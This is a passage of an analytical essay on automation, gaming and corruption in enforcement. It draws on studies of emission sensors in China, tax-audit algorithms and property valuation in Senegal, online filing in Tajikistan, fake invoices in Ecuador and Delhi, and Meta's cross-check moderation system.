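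*Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026), published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, examines the effects of China's decision to add a data quality control system to the chimney sensors, with third parties auditing the readings. Manipulation fell significantly. Reported emissions rose at first, as the cities' figures had after automation, which suggests that factories had been hiding a lot of pollution. Emissions then declined, and the air outside the factories became measurably cleaner, which no factory could have faked by adjusting its own sensor.

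## Tax audits in Senegal: inspectors and an algorithm choose the cases

An algorithm that selects firms for tax audits automates the decision of whom to check, which comes before the evidence collection that sensors automate. Firms have reason to corrupt that decision, because a firm left off the audit list escapes inspection entirely, and there is no false report for a back-check to expose. The official who draws up the list can take bribes to leave firms off it, or extort money from honest firms by threatening to audit them.

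An algorithm ranks every firm by the same formula, which could stop inspectors from quietly leaving out their friends. But inspectors know things that aren't in any database, such as which traders keep a second set of books. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) describes this trade-off for African tax administrations, where discretion lets inspectors use such "soft" information but risks misjudgment, bias and corruption.

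*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a formula chose the other half. The formula's audits uncovered less evasion than the inspectors' and did not reduce corruption.

### How inspectors chose firms

Senegal fails to collect an estimated 23 per cent of the value added tax it is owed, and about 63 per cent of income taxes. In an earlier version of the study, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (2022), Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues describe two main kinds of audit. In a desk audit, one inspector works from the office using the firm's tax returns and any outside data, and the firm may never know it was audited. In a full audit, a team visits the firm's premises after at least five days' notice and can request information for up to a year.

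Until 2018, inspectors chose all the cases. To propose a full audit, they filled in a form with the firm's audit history, turnover and profit margin. The form went to their manager and then to a committee in the director-general's office, which accepted most proposals. For desk audits, each inspector suggested names to the head of the unit, with no particular guidelines. Inspectors tended to avoid small firms and recently audited ones, but no rule determined when to add or drop one. The committee could add a firm after a tip-off, and otherwise nobody had to explain why a firm was missing.

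### How the formula scored firms

The researchers merged each firm's tax declarations with records from customs, state contracts and trading partners, then looked for discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's declaration and someone else's records, as when a firm declares sales of 100 million francs but customs and procurement records imply 150 million. An anomaly is a figure very different from those of similar firms, such as a profit margin that is unusually low for the firm's size and sector.

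The last version of the formula used four discrepancies and six anomalies. A discrepancy scored from one to ten depending on its size, while an anomaly scored one point if the firm was in the most extreme tenth of its group. The formula then added up four years of results:

Risk score = sum over years of [year weight × sum over indicators of (indicator weight × indicator value)]

The researchers set the weights by judgement. They gave discrepancies more weight than signs such as a low profit margin, which may only reflect a bad year. They also gave recent years slightly more weight than older ones. The firms with the highest scores in each tax office went on the audit list.

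The algorithm was a fixed rule rather than a machine-learning model because the researchers wanted inspectors to understand why a firm had been flagged, and because Senegal had few digital records of past audits from which a model could learn. They also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and it predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simpler indicators.

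Whoever sets the algorithm's weights affects every case, as the designers of the Dutch fines system did. In the experiment, outside researchers with no evident reason to favour anyone set them. A permanent system would need some protection for the people in that role. The formula would need protection too, because inspectors received a note listing the indicators, and a firm that obtained it could learn which inconsistencies to avoid.

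### The cases inspectors left unopened

*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the trial's registration, lists 317 full audits and 798 desk audits. Inspectors proposed firms without seeing the formula's selections, and the formula then selected about the same number. The researchers also picked some desk audits at random. A committee removed a few state-owned companies and recently audited firms.

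Inspectors could tell the formula's cases from those they or their superiors had chosen, because the formula's cases were labeled "New methods" in their spreadsheets. The director-general urged them to alternate between the two kinds in a set order. The researchers could not enforce this, and the law did not let them change inspectors' pay to reward work on the formula's cases.

According to the revised abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit that the formula had chosen, and those audits detected 47 per cent less evasion and were less cost-effective. The version that Bachas and colleagues first released in September 2025 gave figures of 18 points and 89 per cent. The revised abstract does not explain why the gap in detected evasion is so much smaller. World Bank reviewers Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the study's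 code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This makes a calculation error in the revised version unlikely, but it cannot show whether the audit records are complete.

Unopened cases probably account for only part of the 47 per cent. For a 17-point drop to remove 47 per cent of the audits, inspectors would have to have carried out only about 36 per cent of the cases they chose themselves.

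An earlier draft, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), was more favourable to the formula. It found that both methods uncovered equivalent evasion rates, but that inspectors' choices led to more in total fines because they chose larger firms. In the 2022 version, the team called its results preliminary because they rested on partial data about audit outcomes, and promised an update from more complete records it was digitising by hand. Better data are the most likely reason for the change. The drafts also used a narrower measure, the evasion detected as a share of a firm's turnover in audits that inspectors had started. This left out unopened cases and the advantage of choosing larger firms.

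### Why reported corruption did not fall

To measure corruption, the researchers surveyed about 750 firms around Dakar in late 2020 and early 2021. Most of the firms had recently been audited. The study's registration lists firms' reports of bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion among the outcomes. Bachas's 2018 slides also describe a planned list experiment, which asks about bribes without requiring anyone to admit to one. Each respondent says only how many statements on a list are true, and a random half get a list with an extra statement about bribery. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of firms for which the extra statement is true.

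Corruption probably stayed the same because the formula changed only which firms were audited. Inspectors still collected and judged the evidence. After an audit, the inspector sends the firm a first notice of irregularities and penalties. The firm has 30 days to respond, and the inspector then has up to 60 days to confirm or change the bill. During those weeks, a firm can approach the inspector to offer a bribe for a smaller bill, whether an inspector or the formula selected it for audit.

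The survey also provides little evidence about bribes or favouritism in choosing audits, though it provides better evidence about bribery during them. Firms that had paid to stay off the list would usually not have had a recent audit, so few of them would have been in the sample.

Inspectors also kept some control over selection, because they could leave cases unopened and they carried out some audits that were on neither list. A dishonest inspector could therefore protect a firm the formula picked by never opening its case. The study has no evidence that inspectors did this for money. They may have skipped firms they knew to be compliant, or preferred cases they understood. An independent team could help distinguish these explanations by auditing a random sample of the unopened cases.

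### Poor data, private knowledge and reluctance

Bachas and colleagues attribute the formula's poor results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Outside records existed for only about 28 per cent of taxpayers. In preliminary results from 2022, the formula's cases were more likely than the inspectors' to reveal evasion among taxpayers with such records, and less likely among those without them.

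Even the records that existed had large gaps. Senegalese firms must give the tax administration a yearly list of the suppliers they paid for services. In *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity*, Czajka, Sarr and Stein (2024) found that 88.6 per cent of the larger firms they studied had filed incomplete lists. On average these firms left out the identification numbers of 83.5 per cent of their suppliers, so officials could not compare the payments with what the suppliers declared. Emails and phone calls to the firms raised the share of suppliers with a valid number by 52 per cent. In a simulation, using the new information to choose audits at least doubled the tax the audits brought in.

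Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so a more sophisticated method would not have made up for the missing data.

Inspectors' knowledge is harder to measure, because it is hard to separate from their reluctance to work on the formula's cases. They chose firms that reported 50 to 80 per cent more revenue than the firms the formula chose, partly because the formula treated low declared sales as a sign of risk. But at almost every firm size, they also started a smaller share of the formula's cases than of their own. Brockmeyer reports in an intermediate version of the study that observable differences between the firms could not explain the lower rate. Audits of the formula's cases were also faster and used less manpower, which could mean that they were simpler or that inspectors put less effort into them.

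For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the main risk indicators or a readable file of the firm's data. In the 2022 results, this made inspectors more likely to open a case but did not increase what they found. Effort therefore seems to explain some of the inspectors' reluctance to open cases, but not the lower yield.

The way desk audits were assigned may also have put the formula at a disadvantage. Inspectors often specialise in a sector or area, but the researchers assigned the formula's cases to them at random within each office. An inspector who knew construction might have had to audit a fish exporter, whereas cases that inspectors chose themselves would usually suit their experience.

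The experiment's largest weakness is that it had no independent measure of evasion. The inspectors whose selections were compared with the formula's also audited the firms it selected, so the amount of evasion they found depended on their effort as well as on the firm's conduct. In Gujarat, the officials who chose inspections also found more extreme violators than random selection did, but the people who took the readings there had less of a stake in the comparison. The Senegalese result shows that the formula did worse when inspectors had to audit the firms it selected, which is what matters to a tax office considering the same reform. It is weaker evidence that the formula selected the wrong firms.

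### Valuing property in Dakar

A second study in Senegal did have independent values for comparison, and the algorithm's estimates were much more accurate than officials' estimates. Property owners in Dakar owe a yearly tax of 8.6 per cent of the rent their property could earn, with a lower rate on part of the value of owner-occupied homes. Officials had traditionally estimated this rent by looking at the building and talking to its occupants. They had little other information, since most leases are informal and few sales are reported to the authorities.

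For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the government between 2021 and 2023 on a census of over 41,600 properties in 94 small neighbourhoods. In 47 neighbourhoods, picked at random, officials valued properties by their own judgement. In the other 47, an algorithm predicted the values from satellite images and from building features that officials had recorded. The economists also applied a second algorithm there that used only a property's location and built area, which they could collect remotely.

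The researchers compared the results with valuations of 2,289 properties by certified real estate assessors, who had more training and higher pay than the field officials. The first algorithm's values were 45 per cent closer to the assessors' valuations than the officials' values were, and the remote algorithm's were 56 per cent closer.

Officials undervalued expensive properties most. Under the tax code, the average tax should have been 4.4 per cent of true rental value for the cheapest fifth of properties and 8.6 per cent for the most expensive fifth. Under the officials' valuations, the rates were 3.8 and 1.7 per cent, so owners of expensive buildings paid the lower rate. The first algorithm raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2 per cent, and the remote one raised it to 6.6 per cent. Under the old method, similar properties also received very different bills, and differences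 between officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in valuation errors.

The assessors' values are an imperfect standard because the economists also used assessors' values to calibrate the algorithms. An algorithm that reproduced the assessors' errors would look accurate. The economists therefore tested the algorithms on properties left out of the calibration. They also built versions using rents and values that owners and residents reported in surveys. These versions predicted less well but still did better than the officials.

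### Ignorance or collusion

Officials might undervalue expensive buildings in return for bribes. To test this, Knebelmann and colleagues asked officials to value properties from photographs. No owner could gain from the answers, yet officials undervalued the expensive properties much as they had in the field. In the census, the pattern was also similar whether or not the official had met the owner. The economists conclude that officials mostly lacked knowledge and were not colluding with owners. The officials were also biased, valuing the same photographed property 31 per cent lower when told that its owner was retired.

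This is good evidence that ignorance was enough to produce the pattern, though it does not rule out occasional bribes. Owners also had little reason to pay bribes, because only about 9 per cent of owners in the study areas were paying the tax before the census, and the officials who valued property did not collect it. In the bribe inequality, G is small when an owner doubts that anyone will collect the tax. Collusion might become more common if the government enforced the tax strictly.

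Officials could no longer choose a property's value under the first algorithm, but they could still influence it because they entered the features of each building. This algorithm had matched assessors' values better than the remote algorithm during calibration but did worse in use, because officials entered wrong details. Knebelmann and colleagues treat the errors as a problem of data quality, but a corrupt official could also lower a valuation deliberately by recording a villa as a modest house. The remote algorithm prevents this unless someone tampers with the maps.

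Officials had one advantage over the algorithm, which was that they were less likely to overvalue the cheapest properties, where an excessive bill does the most harm. The economists suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the remote algorithm for the rest.

### Why the two studies disagree

Knebelmann and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, the tax inspectors who chose audits were highly skilled, unlike the officials who valued buildings. Second, the property algorithm was trained on thousands of valuations by assessors. Before an audit, no one could observe how much tax a firm was evading, so the risk score had to be based on general practice and judgement.

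The tasks also differ in how much the taxpayer can hide. A building's size and location are visible from above, but a firm can conceal sales by not declaring them. An inspector who has spent years in a sector may know about those sales, while the formula can use only what is in a database. Finally, a property valuation can go straight onto the tax roll, but selecting a firm for audit has no effect until one of the inspectors whose judgement the formula was meant to replace spends days or weeks on the case.

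### Who decides what to look for

Someone also has to decide what a selection algorithm should look for, and American tax audits show how much this choice matters even without any sign of corruption. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* says that the Internal Revenue Service has historically used a classifier, a model that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. Such a model would rank a near-certain $500 mistake above a one-in-three chance of $50,000 in unpaid tax. A model that predicted the amount of unpaid tax would reverse the order.

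Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025) that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million returns. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. The main audit programme for these claimants targeted overclaimed refundable credits rather than all underpaid tax.

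A contractor may hide so much business income that he appears poor enough for a tax credit. He may owe far more tax than the credit is worth, but a model designed to find wrongly claimed credits counts only the credit. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the most underreporting were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. Using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, they simulated a model that selected cases by total unpaid tax. It would have selected Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants and found more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more. The choice of objective thus spared some large evaders without any official intervening for them. An industry that could influence that choice could benefit in the same way without bribing an auditor.

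The IRS accepted the study's general findings. In a September 2023 letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) reported a first round of changes to how it selected Earned Income Tax Credit claimants for audit. It then introduced a new risk score, but the Treasury's Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), an advisory group, could not determine from the available data whether the changes would reduce the disparity. In May 2025, the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the IRS had cut the number of these audits and had developed and tested two new selection models, but had no results yet. TIGTA recommended that the IRS set up a process to monitor the models.

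## Electronic tax records: filing in Tajikistan, third-party data in Ecuador, fake firms in Delhi

In Senegal a formula picked firms for audit, but inspectors still met those firms and decided what they owed, and reported corruption did not fall. Tajikistan automated filing instead. In 2012 its tax authority began to let firms submit their returns online, which removed many of the meetings where firms and officials could strike a deal.

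### Filing without meeting an official

Under the paper system, each firm in Dushanbe, Tajikistan's capital, dealt with one tax official, who had to review and sign its return before it counted. The official could reject a return that reported too little tax, or help the firm report less. Officials also had monthly revenue targets for the firms assigned to them. In a 2013 World Bank survey, 32 per cent of Tajik firms expected to give gifts when they met tax officials.

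That power allows extortion as well as collusion. The bribe inequality describes a firm that pays for a false pass, whereas a firm facing extortion is a victim that pays to get an honest return accepted.

Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, tested online filing with 1,498 small firms in late 2014. All of them attended a general training session on tax. The economists randomly assigned 594 firms to receive training in online filing and a helper who registered them for it unless they declined, 296 to receive the online-filing training alone, and 608 to receive neither. About a year later, 93 per cent of the firms with a helper had filed online, compared with 63 per cent of those with the training alone and 59 per cent of the rest. Because the training alone had made almost no difference, the economists combined the last two groups into one comparison group.

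Firms that switched because of the programme saved nearly five hours a month, about 40 per cent of the time they would have spent on tax. On average, neither tax payments nor bribes changed significantly. But the economists found opposite changes when they split the firms by a risk score that the tax authority uses to predict evasion.

| Effect of filing online | Higher-risk firms | Lower-risk firms |
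|---|---|---|
| Tax paid in 2015 | +$3,680, about double | −$2,280, about 40% less (not significant) |
| Share that paid a bribe | +15 points (not significant) | −59 points |

The direction of the changes in tax and bribes is more credible than their size. The bribe figures come from a list experiment, the indirect method that the Senegal team also planned to use. Bribery among lower-risk firms cannot have fallen by 59 points, because by the same method only about 14 per cent of those in the comparison group had paid a bribe. The estimate for the group with helpers was slightly below zero, which is impossible. The raw gap of 18 points grew to 59 because the programme changed how only about a third of firms filed, and the calculation attributes the whole gap to that third. The economists also had not planned to split the firms by risk, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the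 rise in tax and the fall in bribes were only marginally significant.

Okunogbe and Pouliquen think that officials had been helping the higher-risk firms to declare less. A firm can easily redo a paper return after talking to its official, but a return is hard to change once it is in the online system. The lower-risk firms look more like victims, because their tax and their bribes both seem to have fallen. If they had been paying bribes to reduce their tax, it should have risen as the bribes fell. Some owners said that inspectors demanded whatever amount met their targets, and one said his turnover was usually about half the figure he was told to declare. The two abuses may reinforce each other, because an official who lets one firm underpay has to collect more from others to meet the target.

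Lower-risk firms that filed online paid no tax in about two more months of the year. This could reflect relief from extortion, but it could also be new evasion, because filing online avoids an official who might know that a shop was open all month and refuse a return showing no sales. Without an independent measure of what the firms earned, nobody can say how much of each there was.

The firms that lost most from online filing could also go back to paper. Among firms that had registered and had a helper, 22 per cent of the higher-risk ones stopped filing online within six months, compared with 9 per cent of the lower-risk ones. The extra tax from higher-risk firms shrank by more than half in the second half of the year and was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers asked about bribes in early 2016, many of these firms were dealing with their officials again, which may be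 why bribery among them had not fallen. Compulsory online filing would stop firms from returning to paper, but they would still visit the tax office each quarter to confirm their payments, and other officials would still audit them.

### Higher sales and higher costs in Ecuador

Online filing changes how a return reaches the government but not whether the return is true. To check a return, a tax authority can compare it with third-party data, such as the customs and procurement records that Senegal's formula used. Ecuador's tax authority did this and notified firms whose declared revenue was too low.

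Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that most firms did not respond to the notices. Those that did respond raised their reported revenue, and when the notice gave the third-party figure, they matched it. But Carrillo and colleagues calculate that these firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so the government collected little more tax.

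Firms pay corporate income tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. Suppose the tax rate is 25 per cent and a firm declares revenue of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, but third-party records show that its revenue was $150,000.

| | Original return | Corrected sales, same costs | Return the firm files after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Costs | $90,000 | $90,000 | $138,000 |
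| Profit | $10,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Tax at 25% | $2,500 | $15,000 | $3,000 |

The notice uncovers $50,000 of hidden sales but brings in only $500 in tax, when it might have brought in $12,500. An official who looked only at reported sales would count the case as a complete success.

Some of the new costs may be real, since a firm that hides sales has a reason to hide the related purchases too. But for all of them to be real, the hidden sales must have earned a profit margin of 4 per cent, which seems low. More likely, firms moved the false figure to a line the authority could not check. They did so without any official's help, so this is gaming rather than capture. It resembles the Chinese cities that cleaned the air next to their monitors, except that the firms' adjustment did the public almost no good.

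India had a similar experience with its Goods and Services Tax (GST), a national value added tax that increased third-party reporting. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Third-party Reporting on Corporate Tax Evasion*, found that firms under-reported revenue less under the new tax but overstated costs that nobody could verify. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to do much for tax collection in poorer countries, though it could become useful as it covers more transactions and governments get better at checking the rest.

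### Firms that exist only on paper

A firm that needs to document a false cost can buy an invoice from a fake supplier, known in Ecuador as a ghost. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022) found that purchases from ghosts were common among large firms and firms with rich owners. The invoices tended to be for round sums and to come at the end of the tax year, when a firm knows how much profit it has to hide. Slides by Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023) show that many were for exactly $5,000 or slightly less, and very few were for more. Firms have to pay amounts above $5,000 through the banking system, which would leave a record of whether money had moved.

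The tax authority wrote to the ghost firms' clients instead of the ghost firms. Its letter listed the suspect transactions and gave each client ten working days to justify them or amend its return. The letters recovered a substantial amount of tax, whereas the notices about sales had recovered little, probably because the letters challenged specific reported costs, which firms had previously had room to adjust.

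Fake suppliers do even more damage to a value added tax, which is supposed to be self-enforcing. Each business pays tax on its sales and gets a credit for the tax on its purchases, so the buyer wants the invoice to show a high price and the seller wants a low one. A computer that compares their reports should therefore expose whoever is lying. A fake firm defeats this check because it has no real business to protect and will report whatever its client needs.

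*Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) gives an example of how a bogus firm helps a real one evade tax. A copper firm sells copper to a circuit maker for $60, the circuit maker sells circuits to a phone maker for $80, and the phone maker sells phones to the public for $90. The government taxes value added of $60, $20 and $10, or $90 in all. If the copper firm claims that it bought $41 of supplies from a bogus firm, and the bogus firm claims $40 of purchases, the copper firm pays tax on only $19 and the bogus firm on $1. The two firms' reports of the $41 sale match, but the government loses the tax on $40, and the firms share the saving.

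### A model to find fake firms

Delhi's tax department looked for fake firms by sending inspectors to firms' registered addresses. According to Mahajan and colleagues, it chose the addresses by rules of thumb that nobody had tested against data. It recorded only the firms whose registration it cancelled and kept no organised record of whom it had inspected, when or why, so an inspector who took money to overlook a fake firm would have left no trace.

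The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the tax returns of every registered firm. Bogus firms tend to have low profit margins and to trade with other low-margin firms, and the model learned such patterns from firms that inspectors had already caught. The main difficulty was that a firm nobody had caught might be honest, or inspectors might never have visited it, so the model had confirmed examples of fraud but none of honesty. *Who's bogus?* (2018), the technical paper on the model, calls these one-sided labels.

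To test the model, the researchers rolled the data back to an earlier date, used the model to flag firms based only on what officials knew then, and counted how many of those firms officials later caught. From this work, they forecast that at least 75 per cent of the 400 most suspicious firms would be bogus. The forecast depended on records of inspections that the department had not chosen systematically.

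The team later planned a similar tool with the tax authorities in Punjab, according to ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*. It also ran a field trial in an Indian state, unnamed in the summary of *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024). Officials inspected firms that the model had flagged, while the researchers withheld a random group of suspicious firms from inspection. The inspections confirmed that the model accurately identified firms that did not exist, but they did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax.

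### Why finding fraud did not raise revenue

Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons: selection bias and difficulty fitting the model into the department's existing systems. Selection bias could have this effect because the model learned from firms that inspectors had caught before. It would be best at spotting firms whose registrations the department was likely to cancel anyway, so those the department left uninspected would lose their registrations at much the same rate as those it inspected. Without the random comparison group, a department that counted only confirmed flags would have judged the model a success.

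Flagging a suspected fake firm, like putting a firm on Senegal's audit list, has no effect until officials act. They have to cancel the firm's registration, work out which clients used its invoices and collect from them. A dishonest official could sell delay or a warning, as Texas police staff allegedly did for smog stations. The trial's published findings contain no evidence of bribery, and an ordinary backlog would also delay action.

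Even when officials cancel a fake firm's registration promptly, they may recover nothing, because such firms seldom have anything to seize. The Delhi High Court (2025) noted that it had repeatedly encountered firms registered to fictitious people or under stolen identities. Organisers can also replace these firms cheaply, so if officials close one, its clients can buy invoices from another. In November 2025 investigators alleged that one Delhi syndicate had controlled 229 dummy firms and passed on about 6.45 billion rupees in false tax credits, according to Moneylife's *Rs645 Crore GST ITC Scam* (2025). Ecuador sent its letters to the clients of fake firms because the clients have the money.

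Delhi was also failing to collect tax it already knew was owed. CAG, India's national auditor, reports that the city's sales tax arrears stood at about 704 billion rupees in March 2023, and 65 per cent of this had been outstanding for more than five years. Identifying suspect firms more accurately adds little when the department cannot collect from those it has already identified.

### Blocking the credit in advance

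A much simpler tool did better in Delhi, because it stopped false credits before anyone could use them. Under the GST, a seller files one return that gives its customers their tax credits and another that it can file only by paying its own tax. Some sellers issued the credits without paying the tax. In August 2021 the national filing website began blocking firms from issuing credits if they had not filed their payment returns for the previous two months. The block is a fixed software rule that requires no action by an official.

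Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation*, studied how an automated block affected firms in Delhi whose earlier returns suggested that they were generating fake credits. These firms became 3 percentage points less likely than similar firms to issue credits in a given month. The fall was 11 points among those that had skipped payment returns, which the block targeted directly. This second group did not start paying, and most of the firms in it that the block stopped gave up filing altogether, as one would expect if they had no real business.

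The clients' behaviour is the best evidence that the credits were false. Their net tax payments rose by 5 per cent over the next eight months and their sales did not fall significantly. If the supplies had been real, the clients would have had to buy them elsewhere or sell less. They also had not found another source of credits by then, so there was little sign of the substitution seen in Ecuador.

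The gain was still small relative to the problem. Gupta and colleagues estimate it at 1.6 to 5.4 billion rupees a year ($22 million to $73 million), or 1.5 to 4.5 per cent of the fake credits that the tax authority suspects in Delhi. Skipped payment returns accounted for only 12 to 14 per cent of the excess credits, and a seller can avoid the block by filing both returns and reporting lower sales on the one that requires payment. Fake invoicing has continued. In April 2026 tax officials in Delhi announced a case involving bogus invoices for almost 4 billion rupees, backed by little more than a co-working address, according to The Week's *Fake invoices of around ₹400 crore for ₹60 crore input tax credit* (2026).

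Electronic invoicing lets the tax authority check each invoice instead of comparing totals at the end of the month. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Pakistan by Jawad Shah, in which software that verified every invoice raised net tax collections by 10 per cent. That is twice the increase among clients in Delhi, but the Pakistani system was more complex and expensive, and the two percentages cover different groups of taxpayers.

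### The sale that only one side reports

All these comparisons need a second record, and retail customers do not file one. Mittal, who studied Delhi's tax system with Mahajan, reports that when the city improved its information on who traded with whom, wholesalers' tax payments rose relative to retailers'. Almost the entire increase came from the largest firms.

Shops and restaurants can exploit this gap with sales-suppression software, which deletes some cash sales from a till's records and adjusts the totals to match. An auditor then finds accounts that look complete but are false. Many governments have banned the software, and some require tills with a sealed device that signs each sale or reports it immediately to the tax authority. The device protects only sales that a cashier enters, so some governments also run lotteries in which customers' receipts are the tickets.

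## Content moderation at Meta: insiders, automated enforcement and the list of exempt accounts

Delhi's automatic block on tax credits applied to every firm that skipped its payment returns. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also relies heavily on software to enforce its rules, but for certain accounts it withheld the penalty until staff had reviewed the case again. Meta oversees the people who post and earns money from many of their accounts, so it is in a similar position to a smog station that wants its customers to come back.

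A false pass here is a post that breaks Meta's published rules and stays up. Removing a post that breaks no rule also does harm, and the risk of doing so gives Meta a legitimate reason to make exceptions and influential users a credible argument for requesting them.

### How Meta moderates a post

According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, software checks each post against the company's written rules, the Community Standards. Of the violating posts that Meta removes, the software detects the vast majority before any user reports them. It handles clear cases without a person, and human reviewers judge harder ones, starting with posts that are severe or spreading fast. Meta can remove a violating post, cover it with a warning screen or give the account a "strike". Repeated strikes lead to longer posting bans and finally a disabled account. Users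 can appeal many decisions to Meta, and can then appeal some of them to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions.

Two kinds of software do most of this work. A machine-learning classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and Meta chooses the score at which the software acts. A matching bank stores content that Meta has already judged, so software can act on every new copy. One wrong entry can therefore cause the removal of many permitted posts. After a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia, the Board asked Meta to remove wrong entries faster.

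Meta reported on its answer in its update for the second half of 2025. When an entry produces an unusual number of matches, the system pauses enforcement for staff to review it. If they miss their deadline, enforcement stays off permanently. This protects users from a mistake being repeated many times, but in principle people could also flood the platform with a banned image and hope the reviewers miss the deadline.

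### Insiders and policy staff

The clearest allegations of bribery at Meta concern control of accounts rather than decisions about posts. In November 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year. Meta accused them of improperly taking over user accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022). Some were contracted security guards with access to "Oops", an internal tool for helping users with account problems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly fires employees for account takeovers and accepting bribes* (2022) says employees were supposed to use it for special cases such as friends, family, business partners and public figures.

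Meta itself decided on the discipline, but the bribes are allegations based on the newspaper's sources and on internal documents, some of which described workers taking thousands of dollars from hackers. Panorama.am's *Meta reportedly fired employees for hijacking user accounts* (2022) adds that locked-out users often could not get back in through the ordinary channels, so some turned to outsiders with contacts inside Meta. A standard procedure that fails many honest people creates customers for anyone who can bypass it. In the bribe inequality, G is large for someone whose business depends on an account, and L may be small for a contractor.

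Political and commercial pressure on senior staff is harder to document. The fullest account of Meta's procedures is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. When reviewers face a difficult decision about a prominent account, they may consult Meta's local public policy, communications and legal teams, and sometimes its top executives. The Board wanted decisions with human rights implications to be free of business considerations and made by people who do not report to the teams that deal with governments or manage relations with the affected users.

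Meta accepted this only in part. It replied that business considerations will always be inherent to its operations, that public policy is one of many teams consulted and that no single team's interests determine a decision. It also noted that the operations staff who govern the lists report separately from public policy, but conceded that all teams ultimately answer to the same leadership. The Board's evidence here shows an opportunity for influence, but it does not include a decision that a policy official changed to please a politician.

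Governments can also press Meta to remove posts. Specialised teams handle their requests and may take one down at once, even if it comes from an account on Meta's protected lists.

### Coded words and false reports

Users who expect software to check their posts game it by replacing a banned word with a harmless one that their audience understands, or by using a symbol that the classifier has not learned. Meta responds by keeping lists of slurs for different markets and by treating some words as "proxies" for a protected group. In 2025 Meta classed a Polish term for Black people as a proxy after the Board had asked it to list the term as a slur. Outside organisations in high-risk countries now suggest terms for a yearly audit of the lists, but a yearly audit will usually lag behind the people inventing new words.

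Coordinated false reports have the opposite aim. A group reports a permitted post many times in the hope that Meta will remove it or penalise its author. Meta says it gives extra protection to some human rights defenders and dissidents because opponents may target them in this way. The tactic could become more useful with the "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports" that Meta describes in its update for late 2025.

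It is hard to measure how often either tactic succeeds, because a coded post that nobody notices isn't counted as a violation, and a false report looks like an honest one from somebody who misread the rules.

### Why scale creates demand for a list

When the Board began its review, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. The Board pointed out that even 99 per cent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

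Some of those mistakes hurt Meta much more than others. An unknown user whose holiday photograph disappears may give up after one appeal, but a head of government or a large advertiser can phone someone at the company, and a wrongful removal may be in the news by evening. Making the software more accurate for everyone is slow and expensive. Adding human review for a few hundred thousand accounts prevents most of the embarrassing mistakes at a fraction of the cost.

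It does little for anyone else. Meta said in 2021 that it did several thousand of these extra reviews a day. Even if each had corrected a mistake, they would have reached less than 1 per cent of the Board's hypothetical million.

Automation is only one reason Meta has a list of exempt accounts. Meta started the programme now called cross-check in 2013, and it covers posts flagged by human reviewers as well as by software. Hurried human moderators working at the same volume would also make embarrassing mistakes. But software makes that volume possible, and it cannot by itself ask a manager before acting on a president's post, as a cautious junior moderator might. Cross-check restored that caution for some accounts, so someone had to choose which ones.

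### How cross-check worked

An ordinary user's post usually came down once Meta had identified it as a violation. A post from a listed account stayed up, fully visible, while it went through as many as four more reviews:

1. A regional team with knowledge of the local language and context looked at it.
2. If that team found a violation, the "Early Response Team" looked again. This team could apply exceptions that most moderators could not, such as leaving up a violating post because it was newsworthy.
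3. In hard cases, policy specialists and the legal, communications and public policy teams joined the review.
4. On rare occasions, the company's global leadership decided.

If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. Removal required at least the first two reviews to find a violation, which favours leaving posts up even if every reviewer is honest. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a post that breaks the rules, and their mistakes are independent, the post has a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²) of surviving two reviews and a 34 per cent chance of surviving four. Someone trying to keep a post up would also need to win over only one reviewer.

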